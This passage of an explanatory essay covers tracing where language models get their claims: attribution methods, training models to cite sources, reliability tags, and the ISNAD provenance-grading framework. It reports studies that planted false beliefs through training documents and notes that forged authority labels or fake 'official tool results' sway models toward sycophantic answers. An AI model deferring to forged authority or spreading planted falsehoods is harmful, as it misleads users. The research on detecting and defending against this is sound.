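Even if attribution returned the right documents for the Aldmouth claim, it would rank them by their effect on the model. The regional site's reprint might rank above the town paper's original because it was shorter, and the scores wouldn't show which article copied the other. All forty reprints could appear as separate entries, with no sign that they were copies of one report.

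A developer could add some of this information by grouping near-duplicates and sorting each group by publication date. But developers often remove near-duplicates before training, so the original may no longer be in the data. If the scraper discarded the dates and bylines, the order of copying would be hard to recover. Unless developers train the model with source labels, it has no built-in way to identify individual source documents.

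A document's influence on an answer also doesn't show whether the document is reliable. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. After a large dose, the models gave the planted answers 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. An accurate attribution method should rank those false documents highly, because they caused the answers. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, the models made the planted choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on truthful documents. An influence score for one answer may therefore be a poor guide to how the document affected the model's other behaviour.

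Outsiders can't do this tracing for most commercial models, because gradient methods need both the weights and the training data, and corpus search needs the data. Hohensinner and colleagues report that major developers keep their data sources secret for commercial reasons. The developers could run a tool like OLMoTrace themselves, but the public would have to trust that the index was complete.

Access to a model's training data may not be enough either, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If one model learned "three hours" from a reprint and then wrote a practice question about the storm, a second model could learn the figure from that question. Attribution on the second model would lead back to the practice question, and tracing the figure from there to the bridge keeper would also require the first model's training data.

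## Training models to remember and weigh their sources

Attribution methods work from outside the model to find a claim's source. Researchers have also tried to train models to name the source themselves, or to give more weight to reliable sources. Remembering a source and judging its reliability are separate abilities. A person may remember that a story came from a gossip column and believe it anyway, or doubt a rumour after forgetting who passed it on.

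### Giving each document a name

Khalifa and colleagues tested a simple way to teach recall. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, in two stages:

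1. The model trained on all the documents, with the identifiers in the text.
2. It trained on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by an identifier.

The test questions came from the other half, which the model had read but never practised citing. The software let the model write only identifiers that existed.

The position of the identifier mattered. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite documents it had not practised on. It had probably learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, while each question was about a single fact. Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those. But this made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text.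 Khalifa and colleagues got a better balance by putting the identifier at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

### Citing real pages from memory

Those documents were unusually tidy, because every sentence stated one fact in a fixed form and no fact appeared in two documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, other web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents. They identified each document by its title and had a language model supply titles for pages that lacked a usable one.

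Adding the title to the end of each passage barely worked on this material, and repeating it after each fact worked little better. The researchers therefore generated two kinds of practice questions. Some named a document and asked about something in it, so the model had to recall the fact from the title. Others required the model to recall titles from facts, because their answers combined several related documents and cited a title for each statement. The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens (words and word pieces), seven times as much as the original documents. As in the earlier study, the model then trained on examples of answers with citations.

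The table shows the percentage of citations that were right when Qwen2.5 7B answered without any documents in its input.

| Documents | No training on the documents | Titles added | Titles and practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Other web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The practice questions helped a lot, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 23.0 on Wikipedia and 0 on the web pages and papers. GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers could not restrict it to titles in the collection.

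The first two rows also measure something different from the last two. A citation to Wikipedia or a web page was counted as right if the document supported the statement, while a citation to a paper or an invented document was counted as right only if the question came from that document.

### Memory or a good guess?

A model might name the right document by guessing from the topic. This clearly happened with Wikipedia, where Qwen scored 20.0 before training on the documents. It could already produce many Wikipedia titles, and the title is often the name of the question's subject.

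Khalifa and colleagues checked whether TinyLlama was guessing from surnames by comparing its ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The average overlap was only 8%, so the surname alone did not decide the answer. It may still have narrowed the choice, since most of the identifiers in their printed examples include the surname's first three letters. Their test with random eight-digit numbers is better evidence that the model was not relying on such clues, because its first choice was right 39.8% of the time even though the numbers were unrelated to the content.

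Huang, Chen and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles of their invented documents by how closely they matched each question and answer. The right title came 208th on average. The model cited correctly 55.9% of the time when the right title was among the closest matches, and 40.0% when hundreds of others were closer. The topic helped the model cite the right title, but it can't explain most of the correct citations.

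Recognising a document is also easier than remembering that a fact came from it. After many repetitions of the documents with their titles, the model named the title 74.6% of the time when shown the full text, but only 6.0% of the time after answering a question. With the practice questions, these figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

A model can recall the correct title from memory without having learned the fact from that document. For example, it may have learned a fact about a famous person during its original training and only later learned that a certain article contains it. The invented documents largely avoid this problem.

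Huang, Chen and colleagues also merged near-duplicates before training, so the forty Aldmouth reprints would probably share one title, and that title would not lead back to the bridge keeper.

### Source memory in people and in conversations

People also have to judge whether a memory comes from something they perceived or something they imagined. Psychologists call this reality monitoring. As Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) explain in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while imagined ones keep more traces of the thinking that produced them. These clues are imperfect, and people often mistake imagined events for real ones.

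Ranjan and colleagues gave six open models an equivalent task with word pairs. Each model either received both words or received the first and generated the second. It then had to identify the source of the second word.

Every model identified all of its own words when the question came straight away. When the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions started, they correctly identified 76% of the words they had received but only 38% of their own, often attributing their own words to the user. Both figures came to about 57% when the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right. The feedback therefore changed which answer the models favoured, but average accuracy stayed at about 57%, not much better than guessing.

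This experiment tests memory within a conversation, where the earlier text is still in the model's input, so it doesn't show whether a model can remember which training document a fact came from. Four of the six models tested were versions of Gemma 3, and all six are now old.

Training itself leaves some trace of when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could use the model's internal values to identify whether the model had learned about a name early or late, with about 90% accuracy. After further training, the model itself could report the stage for new names about 80% of the time. Neither result shows that the model recorded who reported a fact.

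A similar classifier can predict whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or from the weights, according to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. It could help detect citations that a model added after answering from memory, but it wouldn't identify which training document the answer came from.

### Learning which tag to trust

A language model can give more weight to a reliable source without remembering the source's name. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

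They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Short definitions linked each alias to a name, and each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Training took place in two stages:

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
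| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, the questions always agreed with definitions with the reliable tag and always contradicted those with the unreliable one. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases. It then answered questions about those aliases, and the researchers counted an answer as right if it agreed with the definition, regardless of its tag.

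The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. It learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the ones tagged reliable more when answering questions.

The researchers' partial explanation uses gradients, as many attribution methods do. If a model takes a small training step of size η on a definition *d*, its loss on a related question *q* changes by about

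−η ∇*L*(*q*) · ∇*L*(*d*)

Learning a definition makes the right answer to its question more probable when the gradients of the definition and the question point in similar directions, and makes no difference when they are at right angles. During the first stage, the gradients of new definitions and their questions became more closely aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, though the researchers don't know exactly why.

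They also trained a classifier to predict, from the model's internal values, which tag an alias had come with. With the usual word order, it did no better than chance. The tag therefore seems to have affected how much the model learned from the definition during training. The model probably wasn't recalling the tag later and then discounting the definition.

The differences were small but consistent over 20 runs. They first became noticeable in a Pythia model with a billion weights and grew with model size. The researchers also found them in other model families, including Llama 2. For reasons that remain unexplained, a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, but the reliable tag worked better when they combined the two stages.

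*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that a separate 2023 study found a similar effect. It describes the behaviour as a kind of inference, in which the model adopts the hypothesis that a source is reliable because that would explain the rest of its training data.

### When models ignore the label

Ordinary warnings have worked much less well. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents containing false claims that were labelled as false. The models still learned the claims as if they were true. They did the same with claims labelled as fiction. This happened in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

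One of the claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal in 2024. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study, the belief persisted even when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Corrections that named the real winner worked better, but the models still gave answers consistent with the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

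A warning after training may not help much either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This only slightly reduced its agreement with most of the false claims, but it worked better on claims that contradicted basic science.

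Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on questions that repeatedly showed one tag to be right and the other wrong. The warnings in the later experiments had no such record. This may be why the tags worked and the warnings didn't, though the studies also differed in many other ways. Some labels may still work without such a record. In an informal experiment described in *gabeorosan's shortform*, naming a known fiction author as the source, or quoting an expert who denied the claim, reduced belief significantly more than plainly stating that the document was false.

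### Web addresses in the training text

Developers already have the address of most web pages, which can serve as a source label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website before each document during the first 90% of training. They left it out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

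When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The model only needed to know which documents came from the same site, so the earlier result may not show that models benefit from knowing which sites are reliable. The researchers could not tell whether the model had worked out which groups were most useful or had simply organised what it learned by group.

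*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar speed-up from full web addresses but no noticeable benefit from quality scores or broad topic labels. But in tests on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source information were worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading. With longer prompts, they did about as well as models trained without it.

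Site names affected how the model trained by Gao and colleagues answered. It scored 54.7% on a test of common sense with no site name in the prompt, 60.9% with the name of FactMonster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented names that suited the test, such as one for a fact-quiz site, also raised its average score slightly, and the model can't have been responding to those sites' track records because they didn't exist.

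Similar prompts can affect models that were not trained with addresses. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that asking a model to answer according to a source such as Wikipedia made it quote more from its training data, while asking for the opposite made it quote less.

### Training towards the right probability

Tags and addresses apply to training documents, but a model also has to weigh the reports in its input. For that task, researchers can calculate the right answer and train the model towards it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*.

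In one of their examples, the starting probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, measures the valve and finds it open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without measuring the valve.

The researchers assume a model in which a source that has been right *c* times and wrong *w* times has a reliability of (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *w* + 2). One measurement multiplies the odds by (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1), which for Ava is 9/3, or 3. The table adds a colleague, Ben, who has been right five times and wrong once.

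| Reports that the valve is open | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ava's measurement | 3 | 85% |
| Ava's measurement and Cleo's repetition | 3 | 85% |
| Separate measurements by Ava and Ben | 3 × 3 = 9 | 94% |
| Two separate measurements by Ava | (9 × 10)/(3 × 4) = 7.5 | 93% |

Ava's second measurement is worth slightly less than Ben's because nobody knows exactly how reliable Ava is, and both of Ava's measurements depend on that.

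The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 sets of related prompts. The basic training only taught the models the right probabilities. The full training added penalties for three kinds of inconsistency:

- changing the answer when a report only repeats an earlier one
- responding differently to the same new measurement depending on how many repetitions came before it
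- changing the answer when the same reports appear in a different order

The penalty for repetition resembles the fine-tuning that Schuster and colleagues used.

After eight repetitions of one report, Qwen's log odds had moved by an average of 1.01 with the basic training and 0.09 with the full training. Shifts of that size would take a model from a probability of 50% to 73% and 52%, respectively. Models given the full training still responded to new measurements about as accurately as before, so they had not simply learned to ignore everything new.

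The comparison favours the full training, however, because the basic training included no prompts with repeated reports. Some of the improvement may come from training on such reports at all, and basic training on the right probabilities for the same prompts might have produced much of it. Huang, Liu and colleagues accept that their results describe the whole training procedure and not the penalties alone.

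They also tested how well the training transferred to new kinds of prompts. The table shows the typical error in how far a model's log odds moved in response to a new measurement.

| What was new in the test | Qwen, basic | Qwen, full | Phi, basic | Phi, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects and names | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Longer chains | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Chains that branch and rejoin | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
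| Wording | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Starting probabilities and track records | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

The models handled longer and more complicated chains well but new numbers badly. In training, every source had been right more often than wrong, but the test included sources that were usually wrong. One had made four correct measurements and ten incorrect ones, so its report that the valve was open was evidence that the valve was closed. The models had apparently learned to handle a familiar range of numbers without learning a general rule. On these prompts, the probabilities were slightly less accurate after the full training than after the basic training.

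One experiment simulated people who repeated the model's answer back to it more often when the model was more confident. After three rounds with no new evidence, Qwen's log odds had drifted by about 1.33 with the basic training and 0.38 with the full training. The simulated people followed a fixed rule, so the experiment shows how a feedback loop could develop but not how often one does.

The prompts also correctly stated which reports were new measurements. The researchers did not test missing or false links. Without special training, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always found the right probability in a similar task by Shao and colleagues, so this kind of training may mainly help smaller models.

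### Prestige and false tags

A model that learns to prefer certain sources may favor those that look important instead of those that are usually right. Schuster and colleagues distinguish presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a type of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties say about it. A source can have a lot of both kinds without a good record of accuracy.

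*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) shows that apparent authority can easily mislead models. The experiments attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. The apparently credible sources swayed models far more often than the user did, and text presented as the official result of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive. Preferring an expert to a stranger is reasonable when nothing else is known, but anyone who can add text to a prompt can label it an official result.

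A label with a good record can also lead a model to rely on false claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with a tag that was right only 95% of the time. The model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. Somebody could exploit this by publishing accurate material under a label for a long time and then adding one false claim. The researchers also warn that a bad source could look reliable if it repeats a common misconception, because much of the other training text would agree with it.

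A web address also identifies only the last source to pass on a claim, so an anonymous comment repeated by a usually accurate site would gain credibility from the site's record.

A label is also harder to forge if the scraper creates it by recording the address when it downloads a page. A forger then has to get the claim onto the site they want it attributed to, perhaps through a comment section. When the label is just part of the text, the forger can write it themselves, as hadith forgers did when they put respected names in front of their own inventions.

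## Recording and grading transmitters in AI systems

A scraper that saves the address of each page it downloads records one step in a claim's history. A system can also record each program or model that handles the claim afterward, and grade each one on its past accuracy. Most existing standards and tools record these steps without grading the programs or models.

### Records without grades

The best-known format for such records is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people that produced something, which readers can use to judge its quality and reliability. In the Aldmouth example, the newspaper article and the reprint are entities, the reprinting is an activity, and the regional site is the agent responsible for it. A PROV record could show that the reprint came from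 the article, but someone would still have to judge whether the regional site copies accurately.

PROV also has no relation for one text supporting or contradicting another. Wang and colleagues add both relations to their scheme for AI agents, because a step can affect an answer without giving any reason to believe it. If an agent acts on a false note in its memory, a log of the steps would link the note to the action without showing that the note was false.

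*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to prompts, model calls and tools. Its test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several printer settings, a program scores the predictions, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice affects the next, so an early mistake could spread through many layers. The software saves the prompt, the response, and the language model's name and settings, such as temperature, and links them to the data that came before and after.

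An engineer with a faulty part could use this record to find the choice that caused the fault. The record would not show how often GPT-4o had chosen well in the past. Souza and colleagues demonstrated such searches but didn't measure how many errors they would catch. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was also unfinished.

Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, describe a system that splits an answer into individual claims, searches for evidence for each one, and marks the claim as supported or unsupported. They tested it on investment advice from a team of eight agents and on general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia as the evidence.

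| | Investment advice | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Searches with a supporting source in the top five | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims marked as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |

These figures are hard to interpret. The evidence for the investment advice included the agents' own logs, so a claim could count as supported because an earlier agent had already made it. The Wikipedia questions were easy, such as when the Second World War began, so many of the unsupported claims were probably true but the search found no good passage for them. A language model judged the support, and Saxena and colleagues did not check its judgments against people's or compare their system with others. The system also doesn't grade the agents, so it treats claims from careless and careful summarisers the same way.

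### How ISNAD grades a chain

Raja's ISNAD framework, published in July 2026, adds the missing grades. It is meant for knowledge bases that language models compile from documents and keep updated. Every claim has a chain that lists its transmitters in order, from the original source through scrapers and models to any human editor.

Transmitters are graded as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, and a new one starts without a grade. The grades come from tests, audits and human reviews, and each applies to only one subject, because a model that is accurate about history may be poor at quantum physics. A new version of a model does not inherit the old version's grades and must be graded separately. Raja prefers named grades to decimals because decimals would look more precise than the evidence allows.

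A chain gets the grade of its weakest transmitter, and a chain with a missing step can't rank above weak. Raja adjusts this rule for models that write new text. Extracting or splitting a document can only lose or damage information, so a weak scraper always lowers the chain's grade. A model that writes a new summary may repair the damage, for example by restoring a missing minus sign in a familiar equation. But it might also replace the two hours in a corrected Aldmouth article with the three hours it learned in training. Under the adjusted rule, such a model can always lower the chain's grade, but it can raise it only as far as its own grade, and only if another chain supports the repair.

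A second chain can raise a claim's grade if it shares no transmitters with the first. At least one supporting chain must meet a minimum grade, so weak chains alone can't raise a claim's grade, and no amount of support can raise it above "sound". Raja leaves the arithmetic to whoever builds the system. The paper cites one option, an algorithm called HadithRank, in which the chance of error falls roughly as *p*ⁿ for *n* independent chains that are each wrong with probability *p*. But *p*ⁿ is the chance that all the chains are wrong, which is lower than the chance that a claim is wrong given that they agree.

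A separate program, the critic, compares the claim with what the knowledge base already contains. The chain's grade and the critic's verdict together decide what happens:

| Chain | Consistent | Contradiction | Critic can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all transmitters reliable | Serve to users | Human review | Serve with a caveat |
| Good: complete, some transmitters acceptable or ungraded | Serve with a caveat | Human review | Human review |
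| Weak: a weak transmitter or a gap | Hold and look for another chain | Quarantine | Human review |
| Forged: a rejected transmitter | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Raja considers a sound chain with a contradiction the most useful case for a reviewer, because it means either the world has changed or the knowledge base has a hidden mistake.

Raja searched for earlier adaptations of hadith criticism but missed at least one. *Crowdsourced Information Authentication*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes learning the reliability of narrators and the authenticity of their reports together, also with a weakest-link score. Its slides define the overlap between two chains as the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links in the two chains combined. The chains A → B → C → D and A → B → E share one of four links, so their overlap is 0.25. ISNAD would give the second chain no credit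 because A and B appear in both, even though the separate steps after B confirm what B passed on.

### The momentum of a photon

Raja works through the claim that a photon, a particle of light, has momentum *p* = *h*/λ, where *h* is Planck's constant and λ is the wavelength. It comes from an OpenStax physics textbook that Raja treats as reliable. A reliable scraper extracts the claim, one model analyses it, and another writes the page. Neither model has a grade yet, because both are new versions. The chain is complete but has two ungraded transmitters, so it counts as good.

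The knowledge base already has a page that gives momentum as *p* = *mv*, mass times velocity, without restricting it to ordinary objects. A photon has no mass, so that formula would give it no momentum. The critic reports a contradiction, and the claim goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees that each formula is right for its own kind of object and says so on both pages, so nobody has to resolve the conflict again.

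Lowering either model's grade to weak would be a small change, but it would have made the system quarantine a true claim for contradicting another true one. In an example from the documentation of ISNAD 3.2, released in October 2026, a single ungraded scraper makes a whole chain weak. If ungraded models have the same effect, the system would now quarantine the photon claim instead of sending it to a reviewer.

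In an earlier trial on the same kind of textbook, a prototype found 19 contradictions, and manual review confirmed them all. In every case, both claims were right in their own setting, as with the photon. The trial showed that a model can detect such conflicts, but it included no case of the critic catching an actual mistake.

### Testing the rules on 20,000 textbook claims

The main experiment used 20,000 claims from two sets of physics textbooks. A program assigned each claim to one of two versions of a scraper and one of two versions of a model. It then damaged some of the claims, for example by flipping a sign or swapping digits, at a different rate for each transmitter. ISNAD graded the transmitters from audits of 30% of the claims and determined how to handle the other 14,001. With five subjects and ten runs, each transmitter could receive 50 grades.

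| Transmitter | Claims it damaged | Grades earned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 cases |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 cases |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected in 49 cases, weak in one |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

Raja counts this as recovering three of the four grades. The clearest success is the grade for the worse model, which started without one. According to the ISNAD 3.2 documentation, good transmitters need starting grades, so the audits may have done less to establish the other two recovered grades.

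ISNAD quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter, and Raja reports this as a validated result. But the table of actions requires that quarantine, so the result confirms only that the code follows the rule. The rule also quarantined many undamaged claims. The worse model had a fault rate of 15%, so it would have left about 3,450 of the claims undamaged, although the scrapers would have damaged some of those. Hadith critics would probably have called such a transmitter weak, since they kept the lowest grade for liars and let other reports support a weak report.

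The older scraper's missing grade is harder to explain. Raja writes that it handled too few of the audited claims to be graded, but also that the program chose between versions uniformly at random. Each scraper should then have handled about 3,000 of the 6,000 claims set aside for grading, including about 109 in optics and waves, the smallest subject. The worse model should likewise have handled about 7,000 of the other 14,001 claims, but it handled only 4,057.

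The error rates also suggest that the older scraper was common. If it had handled only 5% of the claims, at most about 10% of all claims would have contained a fault. In the comparison described below, 15% to 16% of the claims served without ISNAD contained one, close to the 17% expected from an even split. Raja also calls the older scraper one of the largest sources of faults. Perhaps the assignment wasn't uniform, or the grading code failed to match the audits to this scraper. Until the cause is known, the experiment only weakly supports Raja's conclusion that rare transmitters escape grading, though that could certainly happen in practice.

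### Almost nothing reached the user

Raja planned to compare ISNAD with a system that serves the claims a model is most confident in. The comparison is fair only if both systems serve the same share of claims, called coverage, because a system can avoid mistakes by serving very few. The confidence-based system reached every coverage target from 20% to 90%, but ISNAD never got above 4.8%, or about 670 claims, even when reviewers could check half of all claims.

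None of the claims ISNAD served contained an inserted fault, which is encouraging, but the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. The comparison would also have been uninformative at higher coverage. A formula had assigned the confidence scores from features of the text before the program added any faults, so the scores could not have detected them. Raja draws no conclusion from the scores about real models' confidence.

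The critic caused most of the problem. It compared words and looked for negations, and could not judge most ordinary prose. Good chains with unclear verdicts go to human review, so the queue filled up. Changing other settings helped little. Making ISNAD slower to downgrade transmitters raised coverage from 7.1% to 10.0%, but correctly recovered grades fell from two to none. Auditing more claims per transmitter reduced coverage from 10.0% to 5.9%, because the grading rule became too harsh on reliable transmitters as evidence built up.

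A reader who commented on Raja's paper suggested repeating the test with a language model as the critic. ISNAD 3.2 includes such a critic, which made no mistakes on a set of 60 cases but passed 39.1% of the damaged claims in the textbook material as consistent. The ISNAD documentation still describes content criticism as the main constraint. ISNAD's *Isnād–Rijāl Framework*, which describes an earlier release, reports that giving transmitters starting grades raised coverage from about 5% to about 10%.

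Corroboration had to be tested separately, because the two sets of textbooks rarely stated the same claim in similar words. One test paired sentences from the English and Simple English Wikipedias, and ISNAD upgraded the claim in all 603 pairs. It also correctly gave no upgrade in eight cases designed to fail. But writers of Simple English articles often start from the ordinary English versions, and an editor of manuscripts would discard a copy made that way, so the test shows ISNAD counting rewrites as independent support.

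A test on two textbooks with different authors and publishers is better evidence. ISNAD found 104 matching pairs among 22,372 sentences and upgraded all of them, though this test had no cases designed to fail.

### Tracing claims across the web

ISNAD grades transmitters inside one organisation's system. Forethought's proposal, published in December 2025, would do something similar for any claim a person sees online. A reader could tap a sentence and see a tree of the sources behind it, with a reliability score for each link.

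The software would split documents into claims, follow their citations, and estimate likely connections where citations were missing. It would then calculate scores, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest, and store the results in public databases where people could endorse or dispute a link. An AI answer without sources would count as a weak source, which would give developers a reason to make answers traceable.

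Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but expects several difficulties. Errors build up when models check the output of other models. If a model identified each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get a whole five-link chain right only 77% of the time. Covering everything would be expensive, and the system would be complicated and most useful at a large scale, so its first builders would get little feedback. People will also argue about who deserves trust, even though they can mostly agree on who cited whom. Forethought also doubts that enough people care, and suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a database for one body of scientific papers.

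Goldhaber and Sourbut, in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, propose a similar system and also think the hardest part may be getting people to use it. Their shared record would store claims, sources and counterarguments, but not trust scores. Each application would decide whom to trust when somebody asked a question.

Storing chains separately from grades seems the better design for a public system. Hadith critics often disagreed about the same transmitter, and later scholars could reconsider a grade because they still had the chain. An organisation that has to decide today which claims to show its staff needs one set of grades, but it can still store the chains separately.

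### Does the method transfer?

The argument for borrowing from hadith criticism and related traditions depends on five premises:

1. A system can identify the transmitters.
2. A transmitter's past accuracy is a guide to its future accuracy.
3. The record of the chain is authentic.
4. Somebody can check whether chains are independent.
5. Good transmission is evidence that a claim is true.

Raja stresses that scholars refined the method over twelve centuries. Their work shows that the method was workable, but nobody has an independent record of the Prophet's words to check the results against.

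Raja has since compared ISNAD's grades for 575,060 hadith chains with those assigned by a rule based on Ibn Hajar's ranking of narrators. Agreement was 0.871 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the software applies that convention well. Agreement on the grades of the narrators themselves was only 0.331. Such methods are easier to test in AI systems, because developers can insert known errors and see whether the method finds them.

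#### Who are the transmitters?

A company that runs its own scrapers and models can identify them more easily than a hadith critic could identify a transmitter named only as "Sufyan", but it still has to record enough detail. The first version of Souza and colleagues' software stored only an agent's ID and name, although their format can also hold model and tool versions.

Claims from a model's weights are harder to grade, because no log records the documents and people behind them. ISNAD could treat the model as the origin of these claims and grade it on how often it answers similar questions correctly. The grade would be useful for common facts, but not for an obscure one such as how long the Aldmouth bridge stayed open. This is still better than treating the missing steps as a gap, as critics did with incomplete chains, because ISNAD would then hold back a correct answer from memory, such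 as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, even if the critic found it consistent.

#### Will past accuracy last?

A hadith narrator's record was complete once the narrator had died, but a company can replace the model behind an online service without changing its name. The new model would then have a grade based on the old model's performance. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate with a different prompt or a longer document.

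Raja's answer is to retest hosted models on a schedule, whether or not the version number changes. This is a good answer because a developer can give a model a thousand new test questions, while critics had no way to test a narrator who had died. ISNAD 3.2 can also look up the grade a transmitter had on a particular date, much as critics accepted the reports a narrator gave before his memory failed and rejected the later ones.

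Grading transmitters takes many checks, though. If a model makes no mistakes in 50 checks, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At 50 checks per transmitter per subject, testing four transmitters in five subjects would take 1,000 checks, and new versions would need testing again. A small team might do better to grade only the transmitters that handle its most important claims.

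#### Can anyone trust the record?

Forged isnads were common, and whoever controls a log can likewise change it. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed mentioned no protection against later changes, so an auditor would have to trust the company under audit not to have altered its records.

ISNAD 3.2 gives each record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and links the hashes so that an edit or a deletion in the middle is detectable. It can't detect missing entries at the end, or a forger who rebuilds the whole log. Optional signatures help if somebody else holds the key, but a signature shows only who signed the record.

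Software might also detect forged chains from the pattern of links between transmitters. *IsnadGuard* uses a network of hadith narrators to look for chains in which somebody has replaced a name or joined parts of two chains. This could work for AI systems in which information follows regular routes, because a forged chain would stand out if it linked a scraper to a model that the scraper never feeds.

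A log can accurately record what a model received and still give a claim the wrong chain. If a model receives the regional site's page but writes "three hours" from memory, the log will show the page as the source, and ISNAD will grade a chain the claim didn't come through. ISNAD 3.2 has a check for claims whose support comes from outside their recorded chain, but the check has no effect with the default critic. Changing the page and asking again would be a better test, though it requires another run. These errors matter because models tend to treat recorded sources as correct, as the wrong labels in LaunderBench showed.

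#### Are separate chains independent?

Two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. ISNAD checks whether chains share a transmitter, a model family or an earlier source, but according to its documentation, it can't detect errors that come from shared training data. Two textbooks can also repeat the same mistaken belief even if neither author has read the other's book.

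Hadith critics faced a similar problem when several chains passed through one transmitter, the common link, but they could look for the shared name. Developers can't see each other's training data, but they can ask the models questions with known answers and count how often the models give the same wrong answer. Berti-Equille's experiments with agents suggest that this count is useful, as long as the test questions resemble the real ones. A system could then give partial credit when two chains agree, instead of classifying them as either independent or not.

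Checking content for signs of a common source is less reliable so far. ISNAD 3.2's version of this check wrongly flagged 37.5% of independent agreements, down from 75% before Raja adjusted it.

#### Does a good chain make a claim true?

The scholars who developed isnad criticism mainly wanted to know whether the Prophet had said something. If he had, they accepted it as authoritative, so an accurate chain gave them most of what they needed to accept a saying. But an accurate chain for an ordinary factual claim may lead back to someone who was wrong, like the Aldmouth bridge keeper.

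Good transmission preserves the origin's reliability, whether high or low. If a chain passes on yes-or-no answers with 99% accuracy, its final reports are right 94% of the time when the origin is right 95% of the time, and 60% of the time when the origin is right 60% of the time.

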